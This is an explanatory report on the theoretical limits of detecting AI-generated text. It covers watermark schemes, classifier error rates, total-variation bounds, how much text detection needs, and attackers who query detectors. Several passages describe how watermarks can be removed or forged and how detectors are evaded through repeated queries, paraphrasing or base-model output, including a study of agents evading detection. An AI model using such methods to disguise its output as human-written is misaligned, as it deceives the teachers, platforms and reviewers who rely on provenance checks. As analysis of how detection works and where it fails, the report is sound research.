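# Theoretical limits of detecting AI-generated content when the adversary can query the detector

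## What detectors decide and what a query reveals

AI-content detection means judging, from a text or image alone, whether a generative AI model produced it. Teachers use detectors to check essays, platforms use them to find spam and misinformation, and AI developers want them to keep machine-made text out of the training data for new models. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022.

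In this report, a detector is any rule that takes a piece of content and returns a verdict or a score. Testing one on ordinary essays is fairly easy. Theorists have used proofs to try to settle a harder question, which is what happens when someone can submit content, read the answer, alter the content and try again. Whether a detector keeps working under these conditions depends on what it looks for, which errors its operator can tolerate, and how much each answer reveals.

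### Traces and keyed patterns

Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, sorts detectors by whether they need help from the company that built the AI. Classifiers work without that help by looking for traces that generation happens to leave behind. Some are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. "Zero-shot" detectors skip this training and compute a statistic, often how predictable the text is to a language model. A trace can be as simple as overuse of the word "quietly", an example given by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models.

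Watermark detectors do need the help of the model's builder, who has to put the pattern in the text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and often several candidates would do equally well, so a random number settles the choice. As Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains, the watermarked model computes that number from a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the watermark, but anyone with the key can recompute the random numbers and check whether the words match them.

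The arithmetic is easiest to see in an older scheme, the green-red watermark, which Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, describe. At each position the key marks a fraction γ of the vocabulary as green, and the model leans slightly towards green tokens. Unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones by luck, so the detector counts the green tokens, G, and computes

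z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

When γ = 0.25, an unmarked text of 200 tokens contains about 50 green tokens by chance. A text with 80 has a z-score of about 4.9, and unmarked text scores that high only a few times in a million.

This test separates marked from unmarked content, not AI from human content. With its key, Anthropic can estimate how likely it is that Claude had a part in a text. It can't confirm that a person wrote the text, and it can't recognise another company's model, which would use another key or method. The result can therefore mislead even when the statistics are flawless. If a student writes an essay in Spanish and has Claude translate it, the translation is marked, while an essay written entirely by an unmarked model shows no mark. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, a support page, notes that a mark may also not show in very short or heavily paraphrased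 passages. Some text has hardly any room for a mark because only one next word would be correct.

Tewari frames both kinds of detector as hypothesis tests. The null hypothesis is that the content comes from the natural distribution, meaning whatever people write or photograph without AI. For a classifier, the alternative is that the content comes from the model's distribution, which can keep getting closer to the natural one as models improve. For a watermark detector, the alternative is that it comes from the model's distribution as altered under a key. The builder deliberately makes this altered distribution differ from the natural one and can maintain the difference as models improve.

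### Errors, and what a flag is worth

The false positive rate is the share of human content that a detector wrongly flags (for a watermark, the share of unmarked content). The true positive rate, also called sensitivity, is the share of AI content that it flags. The detector's advantage is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 0 for a detector that flags at random and 1 for a perfect one. The advantage cannot exceed the total variation distance between human and AI writing, a measure of how little the two overlap.

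Most detectors compute a score and flag any text that scores above a cut-off, so moving the cut-off changes both the share of machine texts caught and the share of human texts wrongly flagged. The AUROC is a popular summary of performance across all cut-offs. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), an evaluation of nine text detectors, defines it as the probability that a detector ranks a machine text above a human one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

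AUROC can make a detector look much better than it is. For example, a detector that scores 2% of human essays above every AI essay, and the other 98% below every AI essay, has an AUROC of 0.98. But if the operator allows it to flag no more than 1% of human essays, the cut-off must be higher than every AI essay's score, so the detector catches no AI writing. The example is artificial, but *ARB* (2026), a benchmark for text detectors, warns of the same pattern in real detectors and therefore reports the true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate first and AUROC second.

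Detectors need a low false positive rate because even a small rate can make most flags wrong when few essays are AI-generated. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, gives the example of a detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, which flags 95% of AI essays and 5% of human essays. If 1% of 10,000 essays are AI-generated, it flags 95 of the 100 AI essays and 495 of the 9,900 human essays, so a flagged essay has about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If half the essays were AI-generated, that chance would be about 95%.

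The two cases differ only in the base rate; the detector is the same. At the 1% base rate, cutting the false positive rate from 5% to 0.1% without changing the sensitivity would leave about 10 wrong flags and 95 right ones, so about nine in ten flags would be right. A low false positive rate matters most where AI use is rare, but operators seldom know the base rate.

AI writing isn't always rare. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on applications to an American public policy master's programme. In the 2025 cycle, it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants, although the programme forbade AI use. The researchers estimated false positives by running the detector on essays from before ChatGPT's release, where almost any flag must be a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.8% of those applicants,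 and Pangram, a rival product, 0.3%. Detectors this cautious may miss more AI writing, so Isley and colleagues think 56% is probably too low. A strict cut-off also helps an attacker, who doesn't have to lower the score as far to avoid being flagged.

The two kinds of detector also differ in how far their false positive rates generalize, which matters a great deal once an adversary can query the detector. A classifier's rate holds only for the population on which it was measured. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written English essays by non-native speakers and found an average false positive rate of 61.3%. When ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the same essays, the rate fell to 11.6%. Those were early detectors, and Isley and colleagues found no sign of a higher false positive rate for international applicants, but nobody can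 test a classifier on every sort of writer.

A watermark detector can offer a stronger guarantee. In the definition that Zhao and colleagues use, its false positive rate is at most ε if, for any fixed piece of content, the probability that the detector flags it under a randomly drawn key is at most ε. This covers every writer and every style, as long as the content does not depend on the key.

### Access, and what attackers want

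An attacker has query access when he or she can submit chosen content to a detector and see the answer. The useful distinctions are about what comes back:

- With no access, the attacker sees nothing and has to alter content blind.
- With verdict access, the answer is yes or no.
- With score access, the answer is a number, such as a probability or a p-value (how often unmarked text would score at least as high by luck).
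- With full knowledge, the attacker holds the detector itself, and nobody can count or limit the queries.

Papers label these levels inconsistently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack "black-box" whether the system returns labels or confidence scores. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) calls a detector "black-box" if it returns only a verdict, "gray-box" if it returns a p-value, and "white-box" if it publishes a score for every token.

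An attacker learns much more from a score than from a verdict. A verdict carries at most one bit and stays the same after most small changes to a text, so it is useful mainly for knowing when to stop. A score changes with nearly every edit. Milis and colleagues note that an attacker can approximate a single token's contribution by comparing the p-value with and without it, which brings score access close to their white-box case. Schnell fairly complains that "98% AI-generated" might be a probability, a percentile or the share of sentences that look machine-made, but an attacker can try to lower the number without knowing which it is.

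Queries can also be adaptive, with each one depending on earlier answers, or batched, with all of them fixed before the attacker sees any answer. Suppose someone must find a hidden number between 1 and 1,000 using only questions of the form "is it above m?". They can find it in 10 adaptive questions by halving the range each time, but they need 999 to be sure of finding it if they must submit the whole list beforehand. A fixed list is a special case of an adaptive strategy, so adaptivity can't hurt and sometimes helps enormously. Schnell makes this point about an examiner questioning a suspected AI user, but the same logic applies to an attacker querying a detector.

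Attackers have two main aims, removal and forgery. Removal means altering marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark. The equivalent for a classifier is evasion, which means getting AI content classified as human. Forgery means making content appear marked when the model did not produce it, for instance to blame a company for a libel. Designing against one aim makes it harder to prevent the other. A mark that survives small edits also survives when an attacker inserts someone's name into a nasty sentence, so the result still looks like the model's own work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that one test cannot both tolerate edits and rule out such forgery, and suggest separate procedures for detecting a mark and for assigning blame.

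Any claim that a detector withstands removal needs an edit budget, the amount of change an attacker may make before the content loses its value. Without one, the claim is false because the attacker can replace the essay with an unrelated human text, which a detector with few false positives will not flag. Milis and colleagues measure the budget by the share of words replaced and by an automatic comparison of the texts before and after. Neither measure fully captures whether the text keeps its value to the attacker, since changing one word can ruin a proof and an essay may be just as good after every sentence is paraphrased.

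### Three ways for detection to run out

People say that detection "can't work" and mean at least three different things.

Some content carries too little information to show whether a person or a model produced it. Nobody can tell, by any method, which of them wrote "Thank you for your email". If a model produced every text exactly as often as people do, nobody could distinguish any of its writing from theirs. This limit exists even without an attacker, and closing the detector to the public does not remove it.

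Evidence may be present in the content but take too much computation to find. This limit can work in the defender's favour. Zhao and colleagues call a watermark undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can tell the marked model from the original, even with adaptive queries to both. They note that a purely statistical version of this guarantee is impossible, so it has to be computational. The definition covers queries to the generator, so by itself it gives no guarantee against an attacker who can query the detector.

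**Feedback.** A detector may have enough information and enough computing power, and perform well, until someone uses its answers against it. Suppose it catches 99% of the rewrites of some AI essay. A blind attacker picks one rewrite and has a 1% chance of getting through. An informed attacker, one who can query the detector, submits rewrites until one passes. If each were an independent draw, 100 queries would succeed with probability 63%, and 460 with probability 99%. The true positive rate over all rewrites is 99% throughout, but the attacker no longer hands in a typical rewrite. (Rewrites of one essay resemble each other, so independence is generous to the attacker. Picking them at random, on the other hand, is about the least efficient way to use the answers.)

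Trial and error also works for forgery. At a false positive rate of one in a thousand, someone who keeps submitting unmarked texts can expect a false alarm after about a thousand tries. This is consistent with the watermark's guarantee, which covers only content fixed independently of the key. The attacker chose the text using the detector's answers, which depend on the key.

Theorists disagree about which of these limits matters most. Some hold that detection fails as models write more like people, because the text contains too little information to tell them apart. Others answer that detection remains possible with enough text, as long as any difference remains. Some argue that even then, attackers can keep querying any accessible detector until they find text on which it fails. A related view is that retraining the detector against each successful attack only delays its defeat. Cryptographers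 have replied that a secret key can protect a detector even while it answers queries. Others argue that keeping the detector secret would not protect a watermark, because an attacker who can judge whether an altered output is still good enough can remove the watermark without querying the detector.

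## The view that detection fails as models write more like people

A language model learns to write by predicting what people wrote. If it did this perfectly, no detector could tell its essays from a person's. Some theorists add that detection by any method gets steadily worse as models approach that point. The best-known version of this view is in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which gives an upper limit on every detector's performance that falls as human and AI writing overlap more. The final version appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025.

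### Overlap and the smallest possible error

The ceiling depends on the total variation distance, or TV. Suppose people produce each possible text x with probability H(x), and a model produces it with probability M(x). TV is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any one set of texts. It also equals half the sum of the differences over single texts:

TV = ½ Σ |M(x) − H(x)|.

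If an email had only three possible replies, people might send them with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and a model with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The differences are 10, 0 and 10 percentage points, and TV is half their sum, or 0.1. The first reply alone gives the same value, because the model sends it 10 percentage points more often than people do.

To find the smallest error any detector could make, Schnell gives the detector every advantage. It knows both distributions exactly, and human and AI texts are equally common. Its best policy is to name whichever source is likelier to have produced the text, and it errs when the text came from the other one. Each text x therefore adds ½ min{H(x), M(x)} to the average error. Summed over all texts, min{H(x), M(x)} is the overlap between the two distributions, which equals 1 − TV. So

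smallest average error = ½(1 − TV).

In the email example, the overlap is 50% + 30% + 10% = 90%, so the best detector is wrong 45% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss. The error is zero only if TV = 1, which means that there is no text that both a person and the model might write.

### The ceiling on detectors

The average error counts a false accusation and a missed AI essay alike, but operators usually need a low false positive rate. By the definition of TV, the model's chance of landing among the texts a detector flags can exceed a person's by at most TV:

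true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV.

If the total variation distance between human and AI text is 0.1 and the operator tolerates a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches at most 11% of AI texts. Among 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-generated, it would correctly flag at most about 11 and wrongly flag about 99.

The AUROC bound follows from the same inequality. The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate, x, as the cut-off moves. This curve can never rise above x + TV, and it can't rise above 1 either. The highest curve allowed therefore starts at TV, climbs in a straight line until it reaches 1 at x = 1 − TV, and stays there. Of the unit square, it leaves out a right-angled triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. Subtracting the triangle's area gives

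AUROC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)² = ½ + TV − ½TV²,

which is the theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues.

| TV | Smallest average error | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45% | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 0.995 | 91% |

In the middle row, AUROC again flatters the detector: 0.875 looks respectable, but about half of AI texts get through.

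Sadasivan and colleagues also prove that no bound based on TV alone can be tighter. They construct a model that places a share of its output equal to TV on texts no human writes, avoids the most common human texts, and copies human frequencies everywhere else. A detector that ranks texts by how rare they are in human writing then reaches the bound exactly. Real pairs of distributions with the same TV can be harder to separate. In the email example, the bound is 0.595, but the best possible ranking of the three replies has an AUROC of 0.565.

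A cleverer detector cannot get round this limit. By the data-processing inequality, processing a text cannot increase the TV between the two sources if it treats the text the same way whoever wrote it. Anyone holding the original text could do the processing themselves and then apply any test that works on the result, so the processing makes no new test possible. Computing a text's predictability, averaging ten detectors and asking a panel of linguists are all processing of this kind. Schnell points out that a crude score may lose some of the separation between the sources but cannot create any.

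The inequality doesn't apply when someone rewrites only the AI texts, because the processing then depends on the source. This can move the distributions of human and AI text closer together or further apart. *On the Indistinguishability of Human v/s AI Generated Text* (Ponde, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated rewriting can bring machine text close to a human target, under the strong assumption that one shared parameter describes how people write across different prompts.

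A more technical objection is that computers don't use truly random numbers. Sadasivan and colleagues attribute it to Kirchenbauer and colleagues, who designed the green-red watermark. A program that starts from one of a limited number of seeds can give only one answer per seed to a given prompt. A person would almost never write exactly one of those answers, so TV is nearly 1 and the ceiling barely limits detection. Sadasivan and colleagues reply that a detector would have to recognise those answers, which no efficient procedure can do without the seed. For efficient detectors they recover the same bound with a negligible extra term, even though TV is nearly 1. The reply doesn't rule out detecting a watermark, because its owner holds the key.

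### Whether training closes the gap

The theorem shows only what happens if the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is small. The pessimistic conclusion also depends on the premise that better models reduce TV.

The best argument for the premise comes from how developers train models. They minimise cross-entropy, which measures how surprising the model finds human text on average. Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020), in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*, start from the identity

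cross-entropy = entropy of human language + KL(H‖M).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(H(x)/M(x)) over human texts, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The entropy of human language is a property of people, which training doesn't change, so every reduction in cross-entropy reduces KL by the same amount. Pinsker's inequality then turns a small KL into a small TV:

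TV ≤ √(½ KL).

A KL of 0.02 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), for example, guarantees that TV is at most 0.1.

Varshney and colleagues had connected model quality to detectability three years before the AUROC bound. They treated detection as a hypothesis test on n tokens and held the false positive rate fixed. If the tokens are independent, the share of machine text that the best test misses shrinks roughly like e^(−nD), where D is the KL divergence per token. A model with lower perplexity, a standard measure of quality, has lower cross-entropy and therefore a smaller D, which makes it harder to detect. They extended the result to some kinds of dependent text, but their attempt to bound the error for a whole class of future models relies on conjectures. The missed share also shrinks as n grows, so others argue that detection can still work on longer texts.

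Ganie (2025), in *Uncertainty in Authorship*, draws the strongest conclusion, arguing that because training aims to minimise KL divergence, detection becomes "information-theoretically impossible in the limit". The argument assumes that the model's distribution converges to the human one "under regularity conditions" as capacity and data grow. Ganie also cites work on structural bottlenecks that stop language models from capturing the full distribution, but expects better architectures to keep narrowing the gap. The subtitle's claim, that perfect detection is impossible, is much easier to defend. It holds whenever a single text could have come from either source, but it doesn't rule out a detector that errs only once in a million essays.

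Pinsker's inequality is also much weaker for essays than for short texts. Price, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* that the KL of a whole sequence is the sum of the expected KLs of its tokens. Suppose a model is off by 0.01 nats per token. Over two tokens, the KL is 0.02 and TV is at most 0.1. Over 500 tokens, the KL is 5 and Pinsker's inequality puts TV below 1.58, which is uninformative because TV never exceeds 1. To guarantee a TV of at most 0.1 over 500 tokens, the gap would have to be no more than 0.00004 nats per token. Developers can measure cross-entropy, but it includes the unknown entropy of human language, so they can't tell how large the remaining gap is. A model's cross-entropy could improve a great deal while its essays stayed easy to tell from human ones.

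### How far the estimates of TV go

Sadasivan and colleagues looked for evidence that TV falls. In one experiment, they trained small neural networks on synthetic sequences from a distribution they had made themselves, so they could compute TV exactly. Larger networks came closer to that distribution.

Real text has far too many possible sequences to estimate the total variation distance (TV) directly. The researchers therefore split the vocabulary into five roughly equal groups and replaced each token with its group's label. They then compared the label sequences in WebText, a collection of internet writing, with those in the output of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 family of models. Across the four sizes of GPT-2, the estimated TV fell as the model grew, at every sequence length they tried.

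An earlier version of the paper used a trained classifier to estimate the total variation distance (TV) between human text and the output of three GPT-3 models, on continuations of 25 to 100 tokens. The most capable model, Curie, came closest to WebText, but the middle one, Babbage, was further away than the weakest, Ada. On abstracts of scientific papers, the more capable models came closer to human text at most lengths, as expected.

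These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because both methods give lower bounds on TV. Replacing tokens with group labels doesn't depend on the source of the text, so by the data-processing inequality it can hide differences but can't add any. If "quietly" and "softly" fall into the same group, the estimate misses a model's preference for "quietly". A classifier's advantage can't exceed TV either, so a low estimate may only mean that the classifier is poor. With either method, the estimate can fall while the true TV stays close to 1. I would read the GPT-2 trend as little more than evidence that coarse traces fade as models get larger.

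Texts are cut short in the same way whoever wrote them, so the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing can't be higher for 100-token snippets than for the full essays, and may be far lower. Labels help only with short runs, since even ten labels in a row can form nearly ten million sequences.

Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that estimating the exact total variation distance (TV) from a finite set of samples is hard. According to Price and colleagues, merely testing from samples alone whether two distributions over n binary symbols are identical takes a number of samples that grows like 2^(n/2), which is on the order of a quadrillion for 100 symbols. Their own method needs a number of queries that grows only with about the square of the length, but it requires querying both sources for the next token after chosen openings. This works for comparing two language models,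 but no one can query human writing as a whole this way.

Detectors give better evidence about TV, and it points in the opposite direction. The inequality for the true positive rate also gives a lower bound on TV. If a detector catches 90% of some AI texts and flags 1% of the human texts it faces, TV is at least 0.89 for those two populations. A bad detector doesn't prove that TV is small, since a better one may exist.

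### Chat models move away from human prose

GPT-2 and the early GPT-3 models were base models, which developers train only to continue text. The chatbots that most people use have also gone through post-training, in which developers tune a base model to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Nothing in post-training rewards the model for matching the average human writer, so the argument from cross-entropy doesn't apply to this stage.

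Several comparisons suggest that post-training widens the gap between human and model writing. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) measured how predictable human and model continuations are in 22 combinations of model family and dataset. Instruction tuning significantly widened the difference in 18 to 20 of them. The exceptions were two families whose predictability barely changed with tuning. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings. Detectors flagged the post-trained models' continuations more often than the base models', and the post-trained continuations also had less in common with a large body of mostly human text.

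Newer models don't reliably write more like people. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a base version of Llama 3.1 came closest overall to human stylistic variation in English. The oldest base model in the comparison, OpenAI's davinci-002, did very well on a dimension of style where most of the others failed.

Results on base models, however, offer some support for the pessimistic view. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) reports that current commercial detectors respond to unmodified base-model text much as they do to human text. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection* (2026), a recent version of the detector Pangram flagged only 3 of 30 texts from one of the two largest base models and 1 of 30 from the other, though it caught an ordinary AI agent's output nearly every time on two benchmarks. Thirty texts per model is a small sample,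 and a miss by one detector doesn't show that TV is small. Still, one would expect these results if learning to predict human text brings a model's output closer to it, and more so for larger models.

Convergence between model and human writing looks possible but not automatic, because it depends on what developers train for, and at present they mostly train for helpful assistants. Sadasivan and colleagues answer that an adversary can train a model specifically to mimic people. Their theorem would apply to that model's output even if popular chatbots remained recognisable.

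### Which people the model resembles

Human writing doesn't come from a single distribution, although the discussion so far has assumed that it does. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) relays the objection that the pessimistic argument treats all human writing as "monolithic". Schnell similarly argues that a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft don't draw from the same distribution, and that neither do two models with different prompts.

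The objection is correct, but I don't think it helps detectors much. The theorem holds for any pair of distributions, including those of one model and one student. Suppose 5% of writers write exactly as a model does. A detector that catches 90% of the model's texts must also flag 90% of what those writers produce, which alone makes the overall false positive rate at least 4.5%. A general-purpose detector has to handle the people whose writing the model most resembles, and the model's distance from the average writer doesn't protect them from being flagged. Variety among writers helps only when the operator knows whose writing to compare the text with, as a teacher who has read a student's earlier essays does.

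*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) works out exactly when this problem makes detection fail, within a simplified model of text. Human text can come from any of a class of writers, each with fixed probabilities for the next token given the last few. Machine text comes from one known model, but to represent editing, each token has probability ε of coming instead from some other distribution, which may depend on everything written so far.

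Whether detection can work depends on the human writer whom the model resembles most closely. If the model never gives a token more than 1/(1 − ε) times the probability that this writer gives it, some pattern of edits makes the machine text match the writer's exactly. With ε = 20%, the limit is 1.25 times. The worst-case false positive and false negative rates of any test then add up to at least 1, which is no better than guessing, however long the text is. If the model exceeds the limit for every writer in the class, Li and colleagues construct a test whose error rates approach zero as the text gets longer. The test requires knowing the class of human writers and ε, which operators generally don't know.

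### A limit that needs no queries

The theorem of Sadasivan and colleagues holds whether or not the adversary can query the detector. If the total variation distance (TV) between human and model text were 0.1, a model's first draft would pass any detector with a 1% false positive rate at least 89% of the time. This minimum would be the same for a public or secret detector, and retraining the detector would not lower it.

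When TV is close to 1, the theorem's upper limit on detection is close to perfect, so the theorem helps neither side. An actual detector may still fall short of that limit. An attacker with query access can then search for AI texts that the detector gets wrong, even if a better detector would have caught them all.

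## The view that more text keeps detection possible

In *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) accept the limit on detection that Sadasivan and colleagues proved, but point out that it depends on how much text the detector receives. One post may give almost no evidence of whether a person or a model wrote it, but a thousand posts from the same account can be enough to tell. The total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing is larger for a batch of texts from one source than for a single text, and it approaches 1 as the batch grows, unless the two kinds of writing are exactly alike. A version of the paper appeared in 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference.

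### How small differences add up

Suppose that 60% of a model's posts contain a dash, compared with 50% of people's, and that the posts are alike in every other way. TV for one post is 0.1, so a detector that sees only one post does little better than guessing. In 600 posts, a person averages 300 with a dash and the model averages 360, and either count seldom differs from its average by more than 25. A detector that flags every account with more than 330 such posts is wrong less than 1% of the time, both for people and for the model.

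The argument works for any difference between the sources, not only for one that is easy to count. A short proof uses the Bhattacharyya coefficient, a measure of overlap:

BC = Σ √(H(x)M(x)),

where H(x) and M(x) are again the probabilities that a person and the model produce text x. BC is 1 when the sources are identical and 0 when they have no text in common. It is convenient because it multiplies. The probability of a batch of independent texts is the product of their separate probabilities, so the coefficient for n texts is BCⁿ.

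The square root of H(x)M(x) is never smaller than the lesser of H(x) and M(x), and those lesser values add up to 1 − TV. BC is therefore at least 1 − TV. For a batch of n texts, this means

TV of the batch ≥ 1 − BCⁿ.

It remains to show that BC is below 1 whenever the TV of a single text, written δ, is above 0. H(x)M(x) is also the smaller of the two probabilities times the larger. Over all texts, the smaller ones add up to 1 − δ and the larger ones to 1 + δ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives BC ≤ √((1 − δ)(1 + δ)) = √(1 − δ²). Since 1 − δ² is at most e^(−δ²),

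TV of the batch ≥ 1 − (1 − δ²)^(n/2) ≥ 1 − e^(−nδ²/2).

With δ = 0.1 and n = 600, the exponent is −3, and the TV of the batch is at least 0.95.

At that distance, the best detector's false positive rate and miss rate add up to at most 5%. An operator who can't accept anything near 5% false positives needs more text. Chakraborty and colleagues' proof uses a detector that counts how many of the n texts fall in a set where the model's probability is higher than people's by δ. The cut-off is halfway between the counts expected from people and from the model. Each error rate is then at most e^(−nδ²/2). For δ = 0.1, about 920 texts bring both rates down to 1%, and each further tenfold reduction takes about 460 more.

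In the worst case, the number of texts needed grows with 1/δ², so halving δ quadruples it. Other cases can require fewer texts. If a model wrote 10% of its posts in a way that no person ever would, δ would again be 0.1, but one such post would be enough to identify the model. A batch of 29 posts contains at least one with 95% probability.

### The theorem and its proof

Chakraborty and colleagues state their main theorem in terms of AUROC. If one sample separates the sources by δ, then to reach an AUROC of ε the best detector needs

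n = Ω((1/δ²) log(1/(1 − ε)))

independent samples. The symbol Ω normally marks a minimum, "at least this many, up to a constant factor". The proof actually shows that this many are enough, and the batch of 29 shows that far fewer sometimes do.

The proof also wrongly assumes that the best detector reaches the AUROC ceiling for any two sources. The three email replies in the previous section are a counterexample, because no ranking of them reaches the ceiling. The proof is easy to repair, because the best detector's AUROC is always at least ½(1 + TV). The number of samples that the proof guarantees to be enough still depends on 1/δ², but for δ = 0.1 and a target AUROC of 0.99, it rises from about 530 to about 920.

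Sentences in one essay are not independent. After three sentences about hospitals, a fourth will probably mention doctors whoever is writing, so it adds less evidence than the first did. A second theorem allows for this by dividing the text into independent groups, such as topics. Within group j, which has c_j sentences, the expected next sentence (represented as numbers) is a weighted average, with weight ρ_j on the sentences so far and 1 − ρ_j on the source's usual output. The requirement grows by a term proportional to

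(1/δ) Σ (c_j − 1)ρ_j,

plus a mixed term that also vanishes when every ρ_j is zero.

The extension is narrower than it seems because the sum grows with the length of the text. For groups of ten sentences with equal ρ, the sum is 0.9ρn, and the proof works only if this is below nδ/2. With δ = 0.1, ρ must be less than about 0.056. For larger ρ, the theorem gives no guarantee at any length. This is probably a weakness of the proof technique rather than of detection, since the test by Li and colleagues in the previous section works on text in which each token depends on the last few.

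### What the experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues also tested whether real detectors improve on longer text. They gave language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and several Llama models, the first 50 tokens of news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, then compared the models' continuations with human text. OpenAI's publicly released detectors and a commercial one, ZeroGPT, had an AUROC near 0.5 on short passages and about 0.9 on longer ones. Paraphrasing the machine text lowered the larger OpenAI detector's performance by about 15%, but it still improved with length.

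Two other results look more impressive but are harder to interpret. In one, researchers estimated TV from the frequencies of short word sequences in 500 human and 500 GPT-2 passages. The AUROC ceiling rose from 0.58 for single words to 0.97 for six-word sequences. But most six-word sequences occur only once in a collection that small, so two sets of human passages would probably look almost as different.

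In the other, a simple classifier's AUROC rose from 0.73 on one text to 0.97 on two texts from the same source. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, combining two independent scores would raise the AUROC from 0.73 to only about 0.81. Something besides the second text must have helped the classifier.

### Who has enough text

The theorem suits a platform deciding whether a bot runs an account, which is the example Chakraborty and colleagues give. A spam account can produce 600 posts quickly, but an account that posts once a day would need 20 months to reach that number. Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) point out in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that other organisations also hold several samples from one person. Conference organisers can pool the reviews that one person submitted, and universities keep students' earlier essays.

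A teacher who has to judge one essay is in a much worse position. Garland (2026) notes in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that the theorem offers no useful guarantee for a single sample when δ is small. Treating each sentence as a sample hardly helps. If the TV between the sources is 0.1 per sentence, the theorem guarantees a TV of only 0.18 for an essay of 40 sentences, even if the sentences are independent. Earlier essays can show how the student normally writes, but the teacher can't simply add them to the batch, because the student may have written those and not this one.

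The theorem also assumes that every text in the batch has the same source, which is not true of many accounts. Suppose a person writes a share α of an account's posts and a model writes the rest. A randomly chosen post then differs from human writing by only (1 − α)δ, and the number of posts needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − α)². With δ = 0.1, an account that is half human needs 2,400 posts instead of 600, and one that is 90% human needs 60,000. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (Wu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound with the same factor for fully machine-written texts in which some sentences are just what a person would have written.

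Commercial detectors also have trouble with mixed sources. GPTZero's false positive rate on admissions essays rose about tenfold when Isley and colleagues counted its "mixed" labels and less confident verdicts as signs of AI.

### Many writers and many models

A batch of posts from one person is a sample of that person's writing, not of human writing in general. Suppose that one user puts a dash in 58% of posts, while people average 50% and the model 60%. A detector that flags anyone with dashes in more than 330 of 600 posts will wrongly flag this user about 93% of the time. With 6,000 posts and a cut-off of 3,300, it will do so practically every time. More text makes it clearer that the user differs from the average person, and the detector treats that difference as a sign of AI.

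Schnell generalizes the problem by replacing the two distributions with two families, one for all kinds of human writing and one for all combinations of model, prompt, settings and later revision. A general-purpose detector has to separate even the closest pair of distributions, one from each family, and success on one pair is weak evidence of success on untested pairs. Both families also keep changing as developers replace their models and people adapt to AI tools.

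Schnell sees no contradiction between the theorems of Sadasivan and Chakraborty, because Sadasivan's concerns distributions that move closer together, while Chakraborty's concerns how much evidence it takes to exploit whatever difference remains. Schnell cautions that although extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, its error need not approach zero without further assumptions. For instance, twenty more pages of standard contract clauses might not improve detection.

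Garland calculates how protecting every writer from false positives limits detection. If one student's writing is within 0.05 of the model's, and no student may face a false positive rate above 1%, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays. This limit would hold even if models stopped improving. Judging several essays together raises it, but the guarantee for that student reaches 0.95 only after 2,400 essays.

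Detection is easier within a narrower family of texts. Schnell cites Jiang and colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. They reported that the detectors separated these essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly and showed no sign of bias against non-native English writers.

Detectors can also fail on a new model even when they were trained on earlier models from the same company. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 versions of OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba models rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained detectors on the results and set each one to flag 1% of human abstracts. Detectors trained on the version they were judging caught a median of 99.9% of its rewrites. Detectors trained only on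 the same company's earlier versions still caught at least 85% for 18 of 20 versions, but only 26.6% for GPT-5 and 3.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

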